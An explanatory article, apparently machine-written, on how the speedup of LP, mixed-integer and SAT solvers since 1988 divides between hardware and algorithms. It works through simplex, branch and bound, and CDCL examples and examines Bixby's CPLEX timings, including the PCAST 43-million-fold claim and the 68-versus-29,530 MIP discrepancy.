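# Hardware and algorithms in the speedup of linear programming, SAT and other solvers, and what the split suggests for machine learning

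## What is a solver, and how can its speedup be split between hardware and algorithms?

A solver is a program that takes any problem of a given mathematical form and either returns a provably correct answer or runs out of time. Companies and public institutions use solvers to schedule staff, run supply chains and plan energy systems. Engineers use related solvers to check chip and software designs.

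Since the late 1980s, solvers have become thousands of times faster, and in some cases millions, because both computers and the programs improved. Researchers can separate the two contributions by running old programs on new machines, but the answer depends a good deal on how they set up the measurement. The same question arises in machine learning, where systems improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because the methods get better. Solvers are a useful comparison because few other fields have decades of old programs that still run.

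In this literature, "algorithmic" progress covers every change to the program, including new mathematics, more efficient code and better default settings. The experiments time whole programs, so they do not separate the speedup due to a new theorem from the speedup due to better use of memory.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y chairs, and earns 5 on a table and 4 on a chair. A table takes 6 hours of labour and 1 sheet of wood, a chair takes 4 hours and 2 sheets, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. The LP is:

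maximize 5x + 4y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 chairs, which earns 21. No plan can earn more, because adding three quarters of the labour constraint to half of the wood constraint gives 5x + 4y ≤ 21.

A mixed-integer program (MIP, or MILP in some papers) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the workshop cannot sell half a chair, the best plan becomes 4 tables and no chairs, worth 20. Rounding the LP answer down gives 3 tables and 1 chair, worth only 19, so a solver cannot rely on rounding to find the best plan.

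George Dantzig proposed the simplex method for LPs in 1947. The constraints enclose a region with flat sides, in the workshop's case a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). Under standard assumptions, if an LP has a best solution, there is one at a corner. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along an edge to a better one until no neighbour is better. From (0, 0) it can go to (4, 0), worth 20, and then to (3, 1.5), worth 21, where it stops because both neighbours are worse. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that the first non-trivial LP solved this way was a diet problem with 21 constraints and 77 variables, which took 120 person-days by hand. Bixby developed the solver CPLEX and co-founded its rival Gurobi.

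Barrier methods, or interior-point methods, go through the inside of the region instead. They add a term to the objective that becomes hugely negative near the boundary. For the workshop, the solver would maximize

5x + 4y + μ · [log(24 − 6x − 4y) + log(6 − x − 2y) + log x + log y]

and shrink μ towards zero, so that the best point drifts from the middle of the region towards the best corner. Each step requires the solution of a large system of linear equations, which makes steps expensive, but there are usually few of them. Since the path ends only close to a corner, solvers often finish with crossover, a simplex-type calculation that moves to an exact one. Barrier methods spread well over several processor cores. Simplex does not: as of 2012, Bixby reported essentially no success in parallelizing it. A computer with more cores therefore speeds up barrier methods and hardly touches simplex,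 and "how much faster is the new computer?" already has more than one answer.

For a MIP, the solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the remaining LP, called the relaxation. In the workshop this gives 1.5 chairs. Branch and bound then splits the problem into two branches, one with at most 1 chair and the other with at least 2, and solves an LP for each. With at least 2 chairs, the best plan is 2 tables and 2 chairs, worth 18. With at most 1 chair, the LP gives 3⅓ tables and 1 chair, worth 20.67, so the solver splits that branch again. The best plan is worth 19 with at most 3 tables and 20 with at least 4, so the solver has found the best overall plan, worth 20, after five LPs. On larger problems, bounding saves most of the work. Once the solver has a plan worth 20, it can discard every branch whose LP value is 20 or less, because no whole-number plan in a branch can beat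 that branch's LP.

The number of branches can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and most modern MIP techniques aim to keep it down. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. In the workshop, adding an eighth of the labour constraint to a quarter of the wood constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y must be a whole number, x + y ≤ 4. With this cut, the first LP solution is 4 tables and no chairs, so the solver never has to branch. Presolve shrinks the problem before the search begins by deleting redundant constraints and variables and tightening the limits on those that remain. Heuristics look for good whole-number solutions early, so that the solver can discard branches sooner. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of variants of these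 techniques, and commercial solvers combine many of them.

### Satisfiability

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of clauses, each of which offers several conditions and requires at least one of them to hold. Biere (2018), in *Searching, Simplifying, Proving*, gives a dress code as an example:

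- no tie, or a shirt (nobody should wear a tie without a shirt)
- a tie or a shirt (wearing neither is impolite)
- no tie, or no shirt (wearing both is overkill)

A shirt without a tie satisfies all three clauses. If we add a fourth clause, "a tie, or no shirt", each of the four possible outfits breaks some clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A satisfying assignment can be checked by substituting it into the formula. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to trust, but modern solvers can back it with a proof that a separate program checks.

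In the early 1990s the dominant complete SAT solvers used a backtracking search called DPLL, after the initials of its inventors. The solver assigns a value to a variable and works out the consequences by unit propagation, which means that whenever all but one of the conditions in a clause have failed, the remaining one must hold. When every condition in a clause has failed, the solver returns to its latest choice and tries the opposite value. Its weakness is that it can run into the same conflict repeatedly. In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) trace a run in which this happens several times on a formula with only nine variables.

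Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) replaced DPLL around 2000. If the solver tries "tie" in the dress code, the first clause requires a shirt and the third forbids it. A CDCL solver traces this conflict back to its cause and adds the clause "no tie", which blocks later attempts that would fail for the same reason. It can also jump back over choices that had no part in the conflict. Modern solvers restart the search frequently and keep learned clauses when they do. They delete learned clauses that seem unlikely to help, since these fill up memory, and simplify the formula before and during the search.

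Worst-case theory is a poor guide to how fast any of these programs run. In November 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The textbook simplex method, which only moves from corner to corner, therefore cannot solve every LP in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. But the smallest counterexample of the new kind has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and working simplex codes differ from the textbook method anyway, for example by slightly perturbing the constraints. At the same time, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves any LP in a number of arithmetic steps that does not grow with the length of the numbers in it. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) covers both results.

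A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three conditions to a clause, needs time exponential in the number of variables, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithm beats that limit only on formulas too large for any computer's memory. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, the algorithm amounts to trying every assignment. Researchers still have to run practical solvers to find out how much faster they have become.

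### Four running times

The cleanest experiment takes two programs and two computers, one old and one new of each, and times all four combinations on the same problem. Here is an invented set of results:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | 1,000 s | 50 s |
| **New program** | 200 s | 2 s |

Write T(program, computer) for a running time, with the program first. The total speedup S compares the old program on the old computer with the new program on the new computer:

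S = T(old, old) / T(new, new) = 1,000 / 2 = 500

The hardware factor H is how many times faster the same program runs on the newer computer, and the algorithmic factor A is how many times faster the newer program runs on the same computer. Suppose the experimenter upgrades the computer first and the program afterwards:

H = T(old, old) / T(old, new) = 1,000 / 50 = 20

A = T(old, new) / T(new, new) = 50 / 2 = 25

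The two multiply to 500, as they must. To turn them into shares of the progress, take logarithms, which convert the product into a sum:

log share of algorithms = log A / log S = log 25 / log 500 = 52%

The split is the same whichever base the logarithm uses. In base 2 the figures count doublings, so a speedup of 500 is about nine doublings, and the program accounts for 4.6 of them. Shares of the seconds saved would be much less useful, because whichever upgrade comes first has the long running time to reduce. Upgrading the computer first saves 950 of the 998 seconds, which seems to give hardware 95% of the credit, while upgrading the program first saves 800 seconds and seems to give the program 80%.

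Logarithms cure that problem only in part. Take the other route through the table, with the program first and the computer afterwards:

A = T(old, old) / T(new, old) = 1,000 / 200 = 5

H = T(new, old) / T(new, new) = 200 / 2 = 100

The total is again 500, but the log share of algorithms is now log 5 / log 500, or 26%. The new program is 5 times faster than the old one on the old computer and 25 times faster on the new computer. Both figures are correct measurements of an algorithmic factor.

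The split is unique only when the factors do not interact, meaning that the new program is faster by the same factor on both computers. In the table, this would require the new program to take 10 seconds on the new computer. The algorithmic factor would then be 5 and the hardware factor 20 by either route, for a total of 100. The measured time is 2 seconds, so there is a further factor of 5 that appears only when the new program runs on the new computer. The two routes differ only in whether they attribute this factor to hardware or to algorithms.

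Interactions like this are easy to find in real solvers. A program that divides its work among eight cores gains little from doing so on a single-core computer, and an old program that uses only one core gains nothing from the other seven on an eight-core computer. The designers of Chaff, one of the first CDCL solvers, took the host computer's characteristics into account. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) and *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) both warn that nobody can cleanly separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms, though both go on to measure them.

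In practice, one cell of the table is often empty. Recent solvers may need processor instructions or amounts of memory that an old computer lacks, in which case T(new, old) cannot be measured. Experimenters who compare old and new programs on a recent computer measure the first route, which gives 25 in the invented example. With different numbers, this route could favour hardware instead of algorithms.

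A factor means little without the period over which it accumulated. If a speedup of F took n years, the equivalent steady yearly rate is

r = F^(1/n) − 1

Koch and colleagues convert an algorithmic speedup of about 50 times for MIP over 20 years in this way, and get 22% a year. At that rate, a solver needs about 18% less time each year for the same problem, since 1/1.22 is 0.82, and its speed doubles about every three and a half years. If the invented results above spanned 20 years, the first route would give 16% a year for hardware and 17% for algorithms. Together they would give 36%, slightly more than their sum, because the yearly factors multiply (1.16 × 1.17 ≈ 1.36). These rates are averages, so a program that did not improve for 19 years and became 50 times faster in the twentieth would also average 22% a year.

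### From one problem to a whole test set

So far there has been only one instance, meaning one particular problem that the experimenter gives to the solver. Real studies use dozens or thousands, and the speedups vary enormously among them. Say a new program is 2, 4 and 1,000 times faster on three instances. The ordinary average is 335, and almost all of it comes from the third. Most studies instead report the geometric mean speedup, which multiplies the n speedups and takes the n-th root:

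(2 × 4 × 1,000)^(1/3) = 20

Unlike the ordinary average, the geometric mean gives consistent results whichever program is the baseline. If program A is ten times faster than program B on one instance and ten times slower on another, the ordinary average of the speedups makes each program look about five times faster than the other, while the geometric mean is 1 in both directions. The geometric mean also preserves the multiplication in the two-by-two table, because over a fixed set of instances the mean hardware factor times the mean algorithmic factor equals the mean total. Even so, a mean of 20 does not describe any of the three instances. Some studies use a shifted geometric mean, which adds a few seconds to every running time before averaging so that differences of a fraction of a second on easy instances carry little weight.

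Timeouts cause more trouble than averaging. A timeout is a run that the experimenter stops at a time limit before it finds an answer, so its true running time is unknown. The limits vary widely. Fichte and colleagues stopped each SAT run after 900 seconds, the default in SAT competitions, while Bixby allowed 30,000 seconds per problem in a large test of CPLEX versions. Suppose the old program has found nothing after 10,000 seconds, when the experimenter stops it, and the new one finishes in 10. The true speedup is more than 1,000. Bixby entered the limit as the running time, which in this case would record a speedup of exactly 1,000. If the limit were 100,000 seconds and the old program still found no answer, the same method would record a speedup of 10,000.

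Leaving out instances that the old program could not solve restricts the comparison to problems it could already handle, where the new program often had the least room to improve. Some scoring rules instead count every failure as ten or a hundred times the time limit. Koch and colleagues point out that an experimenter can inflate the measured speedup almost at will by combining long time limits with such penalties.

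SAT researchers often avoid the difficulty by counting how many instances each program solves within the time limit. Counts are good for ranking programs, but a solver that finishes twice as many instances is not necessarily twice as fast, so counts don't provide the speedup factor needed to compute a log share.

The last complication is that several solvers compete at any given time, and which is fastest depends on the instance. When researchers assembled a standard MIP test library in 2010, the three main commercial solvers had roughly the same average running time, but on single instances the fastest could beat the slowest by a factor of 1,000. Many studies therefore use a virtual best solver, a hypothetical solver that always picks the fastest of several solvers for each instance. If one solver needs 10 and 1,000 seconds on two instances and its competitor needs 1,000 and 10, the virtual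 best solver needs 10 on both. This measures what a user could have achieved in a given year with every solver on the market and perfect foresight about which to run. Adding a new solver can make the virtual best solver faster but never slower, so it can speed up over time even if no single program improves.

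## How much of the speedup in linear programming between 1988 and 2004 came from algorithms?

Algorithms contributed about half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. The main evidence comes from Bixby, who timed successive versions of CPLEX and found that better programs and better computers had each made LP solving more than a thousand times faster. A far more famous figure, a 43-million-fold speedup, comes from one large problem on which the programs did unusually well.

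### The view in the mid-1980s

In the mid-1980s, specialists expected computers to keep getting faster but saw little room to improve the simplex method, which was almost 40 years old. The leading LP programs ran on mainframes and had kept the same basic form since the early 1970s.

Bixby illustrates the mood with a 1986 comparison by Sharda and Somarajan. They tested several LP programs for the new personal computers against IBM's mainframe program MPSX/370 on 16 problems, the largest with about 1,000 constraints. The best of the PC programs, LINDO, solved 14 of them and was on average 166 times slower than MPSX. Bixby estimates that the mainframe was about 15 times faster than the PC, which leaves a factor of 11 due to the software, even though the older programs had stopped improving.

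LP was far from solved, however. One airline model with only 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables had a reputation for being unsolvable. Bixby recounts in *Linear Programming* (2022) that he looked for funding for research on LP computation in 1987 and 1988 and got none. In 1988 he founded CPLEX Optimization with Janet Lowe.

### Bixby's measurements

Bixby published a long-run comparison in *Operations Research* in January 2002. Koch and colleagues quote its conclusion that machines and algorithms had each contributed three orders of magnitude to the speedup, so a model that might once have taken a year to solve now took less than 30 seconds. Bixby and Rothberg (2003) give the underlying figures in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*. Bixby updated them in 2004 and printed the new version in the 2012 history.

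| Period | Algorithmic factor | Hardware factor | Total | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2002 | 2,360 | 800 | 1.9 million | 54% |
| 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 5.28 million | 52% |

The history gives the second total as "3300 · 2000", which would be 6.6 million. The 2000 must be a slip for 1600, since 3,300 × 1,600 is exactly the 5,280,000 printed beside it. Even with a hardware factor of 2,000, algorithms' share of the speedup on a log scale would round to 52%.

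Bixby describes the algorithmic gain as "far in excess" of the gain from machines, which is a generous description of a factor of two. Algorithms contributed 11.7 doublings and computers 10.6, equivalent to steady yearly gains of 66% and 59% over the 16 years. *The Age of Optimization* (1994), an earlier article in *Operations Research*, called the previous decade's advances in algorithms "as important as" those in computers, which fits Bixby's numbers better.

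No single test could cover the whole period, so Bixby combined several. The largest compared two methods on 680 LPs from real applications, with a limit of four days per problem, and used the geometric mean of the ratios of their running times. Multiplying results from separate tests is accurate only if the test sets are similar, so the factors of 2,360 and 3,300 are approximate.

The choice of what to compare matters more. Bixby compared the 1988 program's primal simplex method, the ordinary version of simplex, with whichever of the new program's three methods (primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier) was fastest on each model. He was therefore comparing a single method with a virtual best solver, and he concedes in the 2012 history that one can argue about whether this is legitimate.

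The effect of this choice can be estimated. Bixby and Rothberg report that the fastest of the three methods was on average 7.5 times faster than primal simplex in the newer program, and that dual simplex was 2.6 times faster than primal. Dividing these out of the factor of 2,360, and keeping the hardware factor at 800, gives roughly the following:

| Method used in 2002 | Algorithmic factor | Log share of algorithms |
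|---|---|---|
| Primal simplex on every model | 315 | 46% |
| Dual simplex on every model | 820 | 50% |
| Fastest of the three on each model | 2,360 | 54% |

A user who didn't know which method would be fastest could run all three side by side, giving each a third of the processor's time. This would take at most about three times as long as running the best method alone, so the algorithmic factor would be at least 790 and the log share about 50%. The log share stays close to half even though the factor varies greatly with the choice of method.

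A harder problem is that CPLEX 1.0, the starting point, was not necessarily the best LP program of 1988. It grew out of a program that Bixby began writing for the classroom in 1983. If it was 11 times slower than the mainframe programs, as LINDO had been two years earlier, then the best available program would have improved by a factor of 300 instead of 3,300, and algorithms' share of the speedup on a log scale would fall to 44%. This is hypothetical, but it is consistent with Bixby's claim, since he claims the speedup for "at least one LP code".

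The average of 66% a year comes from an exceptionally good period for LP. The leading programs had changed little in the years before 1988, and Bixby saw essentially no improvement in the standard LP algorithms between 2004 and 2012.

### Where the gains came from

The revival began with a theoretical result in 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan proved that an algorithm could solve LPs in polynomial time, but the method was of little practical use. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a polynomial-time algorithm that also looked fast in practice. AT&T built a commercial system, KORBX, around it and largely failed to sell it. Other researchers noticed that Karmarkar's method was closely related to older work on logarithmic barriers, and they used this connection to develop the barrier methods that solvers use today. By about 1991 OB1, a leading barrier program by Irvin Lustig, Roy Marsten and David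 Shanno, was in general circulation.

Competition from barrier methods sent developers back to simplex, where the largest single improvement was to make the dual simplex method a general-purpose solver. Every LP has a companion problem, its dual, which looks for the tightest bound on the best possible plan. In the workshop example, a weighted sum of the two constraints gave the bound of 21. The dual problem is to find the weights, u for labour and v for wood:

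minimize 24u + 6v, subject to 6u + v ≥ 5, 4u + 2v ≥ 4, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0

The answer is u = 3/4 and v = 1/2, which gives 21, the same value as the best plan. Primal simplex maintains a feasible plan and improves it until no better one exists, while dual simplex maintains a valid bound and tightens it until the corresponding plan is feasible. Carlton Lemke proposed dual simplex in 1954, but for decades programs used it almost only inside branch and bound, to re-solve an LP after adding a constraint.

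The "unsolvable" airline model, LAU2, changed that. It came from United Airlines, which was to buy Cray computers if someone could solve the model. CPLEX 1.0 ran for seven hours on a Cray without finding a feasible corner. The model was highly degenerate, meaning that many constraints meet at the same corner, so the simplex method can take step after step without leaving that corner. After Bixby added a way to handle degeneracy, CPLEX could solve the model, but slowly. OB1 then solved it in 1,200 seconds, and John Gregory of Cray Research recommended giving up on simplex.

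Bixby tried the dual instead, guessing it might be less degenerate. He then changed the pricing rule, which determines the edge the solver follows. Dantzig's original rule takes the edge with the greatest gain per unit of the variable the solver is increasing, so its choice depends on the units. If the workshop counted chairs by the dozen, it would earn 48 per unit of chairs instead of 4, and Dantzig's rule would start with chairs instead of tables. Steepest-edge pricing takes the edge with the greatest gain per unit of distance along it. This requires more calculation at each step but usually far fewer steps.

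Bixby's 2022 lecture gives the times for LAU2 with a single version of the program, CPLEX 3.0, on one workstation:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 s |
| Dual simplex, Dantzig's pricing rule | 2,440 s |
| Barrier | 1,400 s |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge pricing | 273 s |

On LAU2, switching from primal to dual simplex made the solver 11 times faster, and steepest-edge pricing made it another 9 times faster, for a total speedup of about 100 on the same hardware. This is probably more than a typical model would gain, because LAU2 is the model that prompted the work. In recent timings from the same lecture, dual simplex was the slowest method on an American Airlines crew-scheduling model with 837 constraints and 1.3 million variables, taking 416 seconds compared with 93 for primal simplex and 26 for barrier. This variation is why choosing the fastest method for each model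 raises the average so much.

Another source of speed was sparse linear algebra. Each simplex step solves systems of linear equations built from the constraints. In a large model, nearly all the coefficients are zero, because each variable appears in only a few constraints. The largest problem that Bixby and Rothberg list has 10.8 million constraints and 19.9 million variables, but only about one coefficient in 4.4 million is nonzero. In 1988, John Gilbert and Tim Peierls showed how to solve such systems in time proportional to the arithmetic on the nonzero numbers, without spending time on the zeros. Bixby counts the resulting improvement for large models among the most important advances of the period. His list does not include presolve, which was older. Whizard, a mainframe program from 1980, had one of the first really successful versions.

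Barrier methods also gained from better linear algebra, and their hardware and algorithmic gains are particularly hard to separate. Each barrier step factorizes a large sparse matrix, and the order in which the program eliminates the variables determines how many zeros become nonzero. In the early to mid-1990s, CPLEX and the computer maker SGI built a new barrier solver together. According to Bixby's lecture, SGI's latest hardware made it 3 to 4 times faster, running on eight processors 4 to 5 times, and a better elimination order 3 to 4 times. The new solver was about 40 times faster than OSL, IBM's competing program. When American Airlines and US Air were considering a merger and needed to evaluate their combined fleet quickly, OSL took three to four hours and the new solver took five minutes.

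The eight processors are hardware, but the solver could use them only because programmers had parallelized the code. If we take the middle of each range, algorithms account for 31% of the speedup on a log scale when the parallel speedup counts as hardware, and 69% when it counts as software.

### The 43-million-fold speedup

The best-known claim about LP progress appeared in *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Under the heading "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", a sidebar cites an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and LP algorithms of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. The sidebar splits this speedup of roughly 43 million times into factors of 1,000 for processors and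 43,000 for algorithms.

The measurements behind this are almost certainly Bixby's. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On 13 November 2002 he started CPLEX 1.0 on it, on a PC with a 2 GHz Pentium 4 processor, and the program finished 29.8 days later. The same computer gave these times for later versions, including one for CPLEX 8.0 that Bixby and Rothberg report:

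| Program | Time | Speedup over CPLEX 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 8.0 (2002) | 86.7 s | 29,700 |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 s | 43,500 |

Nobody timed the model on a computer from 1988. The 82 years appear to be the 29.8 days multiplied by an assumed hardware factor:

29.8 days × 1,000 = 29,800 days ≈ 82 years

Bixby measured two cells of the two-by-two table, the old and the new program on the new computer, and someone filled in the cell for the old program on the old computer by multiplication. With Bixby's hardware factors, 800 up to 2002 and 1,600 up to 2004, the same calculation gives 65 and 130 years. The calculation also assumes that a 1988 computer could have held the model in memory. One list of the variables' values, at eight bytes each, takes nearly 13 megabytes, about twenty times the memory of the PCs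 in the 1986 comparison.

The factor of 43,500 is much more reliable. It comes from running two programs to completion on the same computer, so it involves no hardware estimate and no timeout. If Bixby had stopped CPLEX 1.0 after four days, the limit in the test on 680 problems, and used that as its running time, he would have recorded a speedup of only 5,800. According to the 2015 slides, every version used primal simplex, so barrier methods, dual simplex and the choice among three methods did not contribute to the gain. This result alone refutes the belief that the simplex method could not be improved much further.

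The PCAST example is weak evidence about a typical LP. Algorithms made its production-planning model 43,000 times faster to solve, which is 13 times Bixby's average of 3,300 and well over 100 times the rough estimate of 315 for primal simplex alone. Size is probably part of the reason. According to Koch and colleagues, CPLEX became only 2.3 times faster on average over 677 LPs between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 times faster on models with over 500,000 constraints. On the production-planning model, which has 401,640 constraints, the 2002 version was 62 times faster than the 1997 version. With speedups of 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms, the PCAST example attributes 61% of the total to algorithms on a log scale, compared with 52% in Bixby's broader figures.

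PCAST used the example to support a general claim that "in many areas" gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Edward Lazowska, who had co-chaired the PCAST working group, later made a stronger claim. In March 2011 *The New York Times* quoted him as saying that algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial", according to *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), a notice from his department at the University of Washington, UW CSE. A post with the same title by the Computing Community Consortium adds that Lazowska saw recent progress in language understanding, speech recognition and computer vision as evidence of the same pattern, though he admitted that it was harder to measure there.

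Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, object that LP is a single case study and is not guaranteed to be representative of other algorithms. The same objection applies within LP, because PCAST's example was a single model. Some retellings of the broader measurements also credit algorithms with the hardware gains. In Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)*, Bixby says that "LP algorithms" alone became five million times faster between 1988 and 2004, but that figure includes the factor of 1,600 that came from faster machines.

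## Why do published speedups for mixed-integer programming range from 68 to 29,530 for the same software?

The two figures differ mainly in how they treat models that neither of the versions being compared could solve within the time limit. Both are speedups of CPLEX from version 1.2 (1991), the first that could solve MIPs, to version 11.0 (2007). Bixby measured the speedup from each version to the next and multiplied the results, which gives 29,530. Andrea Lodi, an optimization researcher, compared the oldest version directly with the newest and got 67.9. Neither figure includes gains from hardware.

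### Two results from one set of runs

In late 2007 Bixby recompiled twelve CPLEX versions and ran them on a bank of identical computers, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) per model. Companies and universities had supplied the models over almost twenty years. According to Bixby's 2015 slides, he started with 2,791 models and removed 559 easy ones, 348 duplicates and 22 with very hard LPs, leaving 1,852. (The subtraction gives 1,862, and the 2012 history gives 1,892, but these differences hardly matter.) Removing the easy models probably raised the measured speedup, since a new version cannot save much time on a model that the old one solves in a second.

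For each pair of consecutive versions, Bixby compared solution times on the models that at least one of the two had solved, counting each timeout as the time limit. He took the geometric mean of the ratios for each pair and multiplied the eleven means. Version 2.1 was about 3.1 times faster than 1.2, version 3.0 nearly 5.5 times faster than 2.1, and version 6.5 more than 10 times faster than 6.0. These three speedups multiply to about 170, more than twice Lodi's figure for all eleven.

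Koch and colleagues report Lodi's results, which include a geometric mean speedup of 67.9 over 1,734 models. Lodi also found that version 1.2 solved 15.0% of a set of 1,852 models and version 11.0 solved 67.1%, again with a limit of 30,000 seconds. The versions, the time limit and the number of models all match Bixby's test, so Lodi and Bixby were very probably summarizing the same runs.

### What happens to the unsolved models

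Suppose three successive versions of a program run on three models with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Q | timeout | 10 s | 1 s |
| R | timeout | timeout | 100 s |

Bixby's method compares versions 1 and 2 only on P and Q, because neither version solved R. If version 1's timeout on Q is counted as the time limit, the speedup is 1,000 on both models, so the mean is also 1,000. Versions 2 and 3 are compared on all three models, with speedups of 1, 10 and 100 and a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two means gives a total speedup of 1,000 × 10 = 10,000.

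Comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives speedups of 1,000 on P, 10,000 on Q and 100 on R. Their geometric mean is 1,000, a tenth of the chained result.

The discrepancy arises because the first step leaves out R. If every step covered the same models, the geometric means would multiply exactly. Leaving R out amounts to assuming that it became 1,000 times faster, like the other two. If R were included with the limit entered for both versions, it would count as no faster, a speedup of 1. The first step would then be (1,000 × 1,000 × 1)^(1/3) = 100, and the product would be 1,000, as in the direct comparison.

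This gives a rule for converting one kind of figure into the other. If step k has a chained speedup of G_k, measured on a share p_k of the models, then

direct speedup = G_1^p_1 × G_2^p_2 × …

In the example, this is 1,000^(2/3) × 10^1 = 1,000.

The rule can be tried on CPLEX. Hvattum, Løkketangen and Glover (2012), in *Comparisons of Commercial MIP Solvers and an Adaptive Memory (Tabu Search) Procedure*, quote two estimates of the speedup from version 6.5 to version 11. One is about 30, which looks like a chained figure, and the other is Lodi's 7.47. They also quote the share of models that version 6.5 solved, 46.5%. Dividing the totals by these estimates gives the speedups for the earlier versions. The fourth column below shows the exponent that turns the chained figure into the direct one:

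| CPLEX versions | Chained | Direct | Exponent | Models solved, first and last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 6.5 | about 980 | 9.1 | 0.32 | 15.0%, 46.5% |
| 6.5 to 11.0 | about 30 | 7.47 | 0.59 | 46.5%, 67.1% |
| 1.2 to 11.0 | 29,530 | 67.9 | 0.41 | 15.0%, 67.1% |

If unsolved models explain the gap, each exponent should be close to the share of models compared in that period, which should lie roughly between the two percentages in the last column. Every row fits this. Most of the gap comes from the versions before 6.5, when more than half of the models could not yet be solved by any CPLEX version and so did not affect Bixby's figure.

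The direct figure is almost certainly too low. It counts models that neither version solved as showing no progress, and it understates the old version's running time on the roughly 52% of models that only the new version solved. If version 1.2 would have needed ten times the time limit on each of those, Lodi's figure would rise from 68 to about 225. A direct comparison with this time limit could hardly have produced 29,530, because even if version 1.2 had failed on every model, version 11.0 would have had to solve them in about one second on average.

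The chained figure can be too high or too low. Timeouts lower the speedup measured at each step too, but a model often enters a step only because the newer version did well on it, which raises the figure. In the invented example, suppose version 1 would need 20,000 seconds for Q without a time limit. If it would also need 20,000 seconds for R, the true mean speedup is about 1,600, a sixth of the chained figure. If it would need ten years for R, the true mean is about 40,000, four times the chained figure. We can't tell from the runs which case is closer to the truth, because they all stopped at the limit.

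Whether algorithms or hardware contributed more depends on the method used to measure the algorithmic speedup. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010), which describes a new test library, combines an algorithmic factor of 55,000 for CPLEX 1.2 to 12.2 with faster machines to get a total speedup of "something like 100 million" over 20 years. This implies a hardware factor of about 1,800, or about 400 over the 16 years of Bixby's test if computers improved at a steady rate. On a log scale, algorithms then account for 63% of the speedup using the chained figure of 29,530, but 41% using the direct figure of 67.9. The corresponding yearly gains from algorithms are 90% and 30%.

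### The jump of 1998

The largest step in Bixby's chain, more than a factor of 10, came with CPLEX 6.5. Its developers went through about thirty years of published research and put as much of it as they could into the program, rather than discovering a new method.

Much of this research concerned cutting planes. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson used them in 1954 to find the shortest tour of a few dozen American cities, and a few years later Ralph Gomory published a general method for generating them. The workshop's cut, x + y ≤ 4, is of this type. In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg added cuts and presolve to IBM's MPSX and solved real problems that had looked intractable. Van Roy and Wolsey did the same with another commercial program, SCICONIC, in 1987. Yet Bixby found that the MIP solvers on general sale still used mostly 1970s methods. They became faster only because computers and LP algorithms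 did. Most researchers thought Gomory's general cuts were useless in practice until Balas, Ceria, Cornuéjols and Natraj revisited them in 1996.

Faster LP algorithms speed up every branch, and the jump of nearly 5.5 times in version 3.0 came from the mature dual simplex method. Bixby's slides also show slow LPs holding up the search, in an airline-style schedule-generation model with 157,323 constraints. The first LP took 18 hours. The solver then needed 92 days to examine 1,710 branches, which is few for a MIP, and its first whole-number plan was still up to 3.7% from the best possible.

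Stronger constraints are the other way to save time. Suppose a warehouse can send up to 10 pallets to each of ten customers, but only if its owner pays to open it. Let y be 1 if the warehouse opens and 0 if it doesn't, and let x_j be the number of pallets for customer j. A modeller might write a single constraint:

x_1 + x_2 + … + x_10 ≤ 100y

If only one customer places an order, for 10 pallets, y = 0.1 satisfies this in the LP at a tenth of the opening cost. The solver then has to branch to rule out a tenth of a warehouse. But the limits on individual customers also imply x_j ≤ 10y for each j. With these constraints, the same order forces y to be 1 in the first LP. They exclude no real plan, and CPLEX 6.5 could derive them automatically.

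Sometimes such reasoning makes the difference between a solution and none. One customer sent Bixby a model with only 51 variables. After 1.4 days and 32 million branches, the solver had improved neither its best plan nor its bound. He reduced the difficulty to this problem, in which x and y can be any whole numbers, including negative ones:

maximize x + y, subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1

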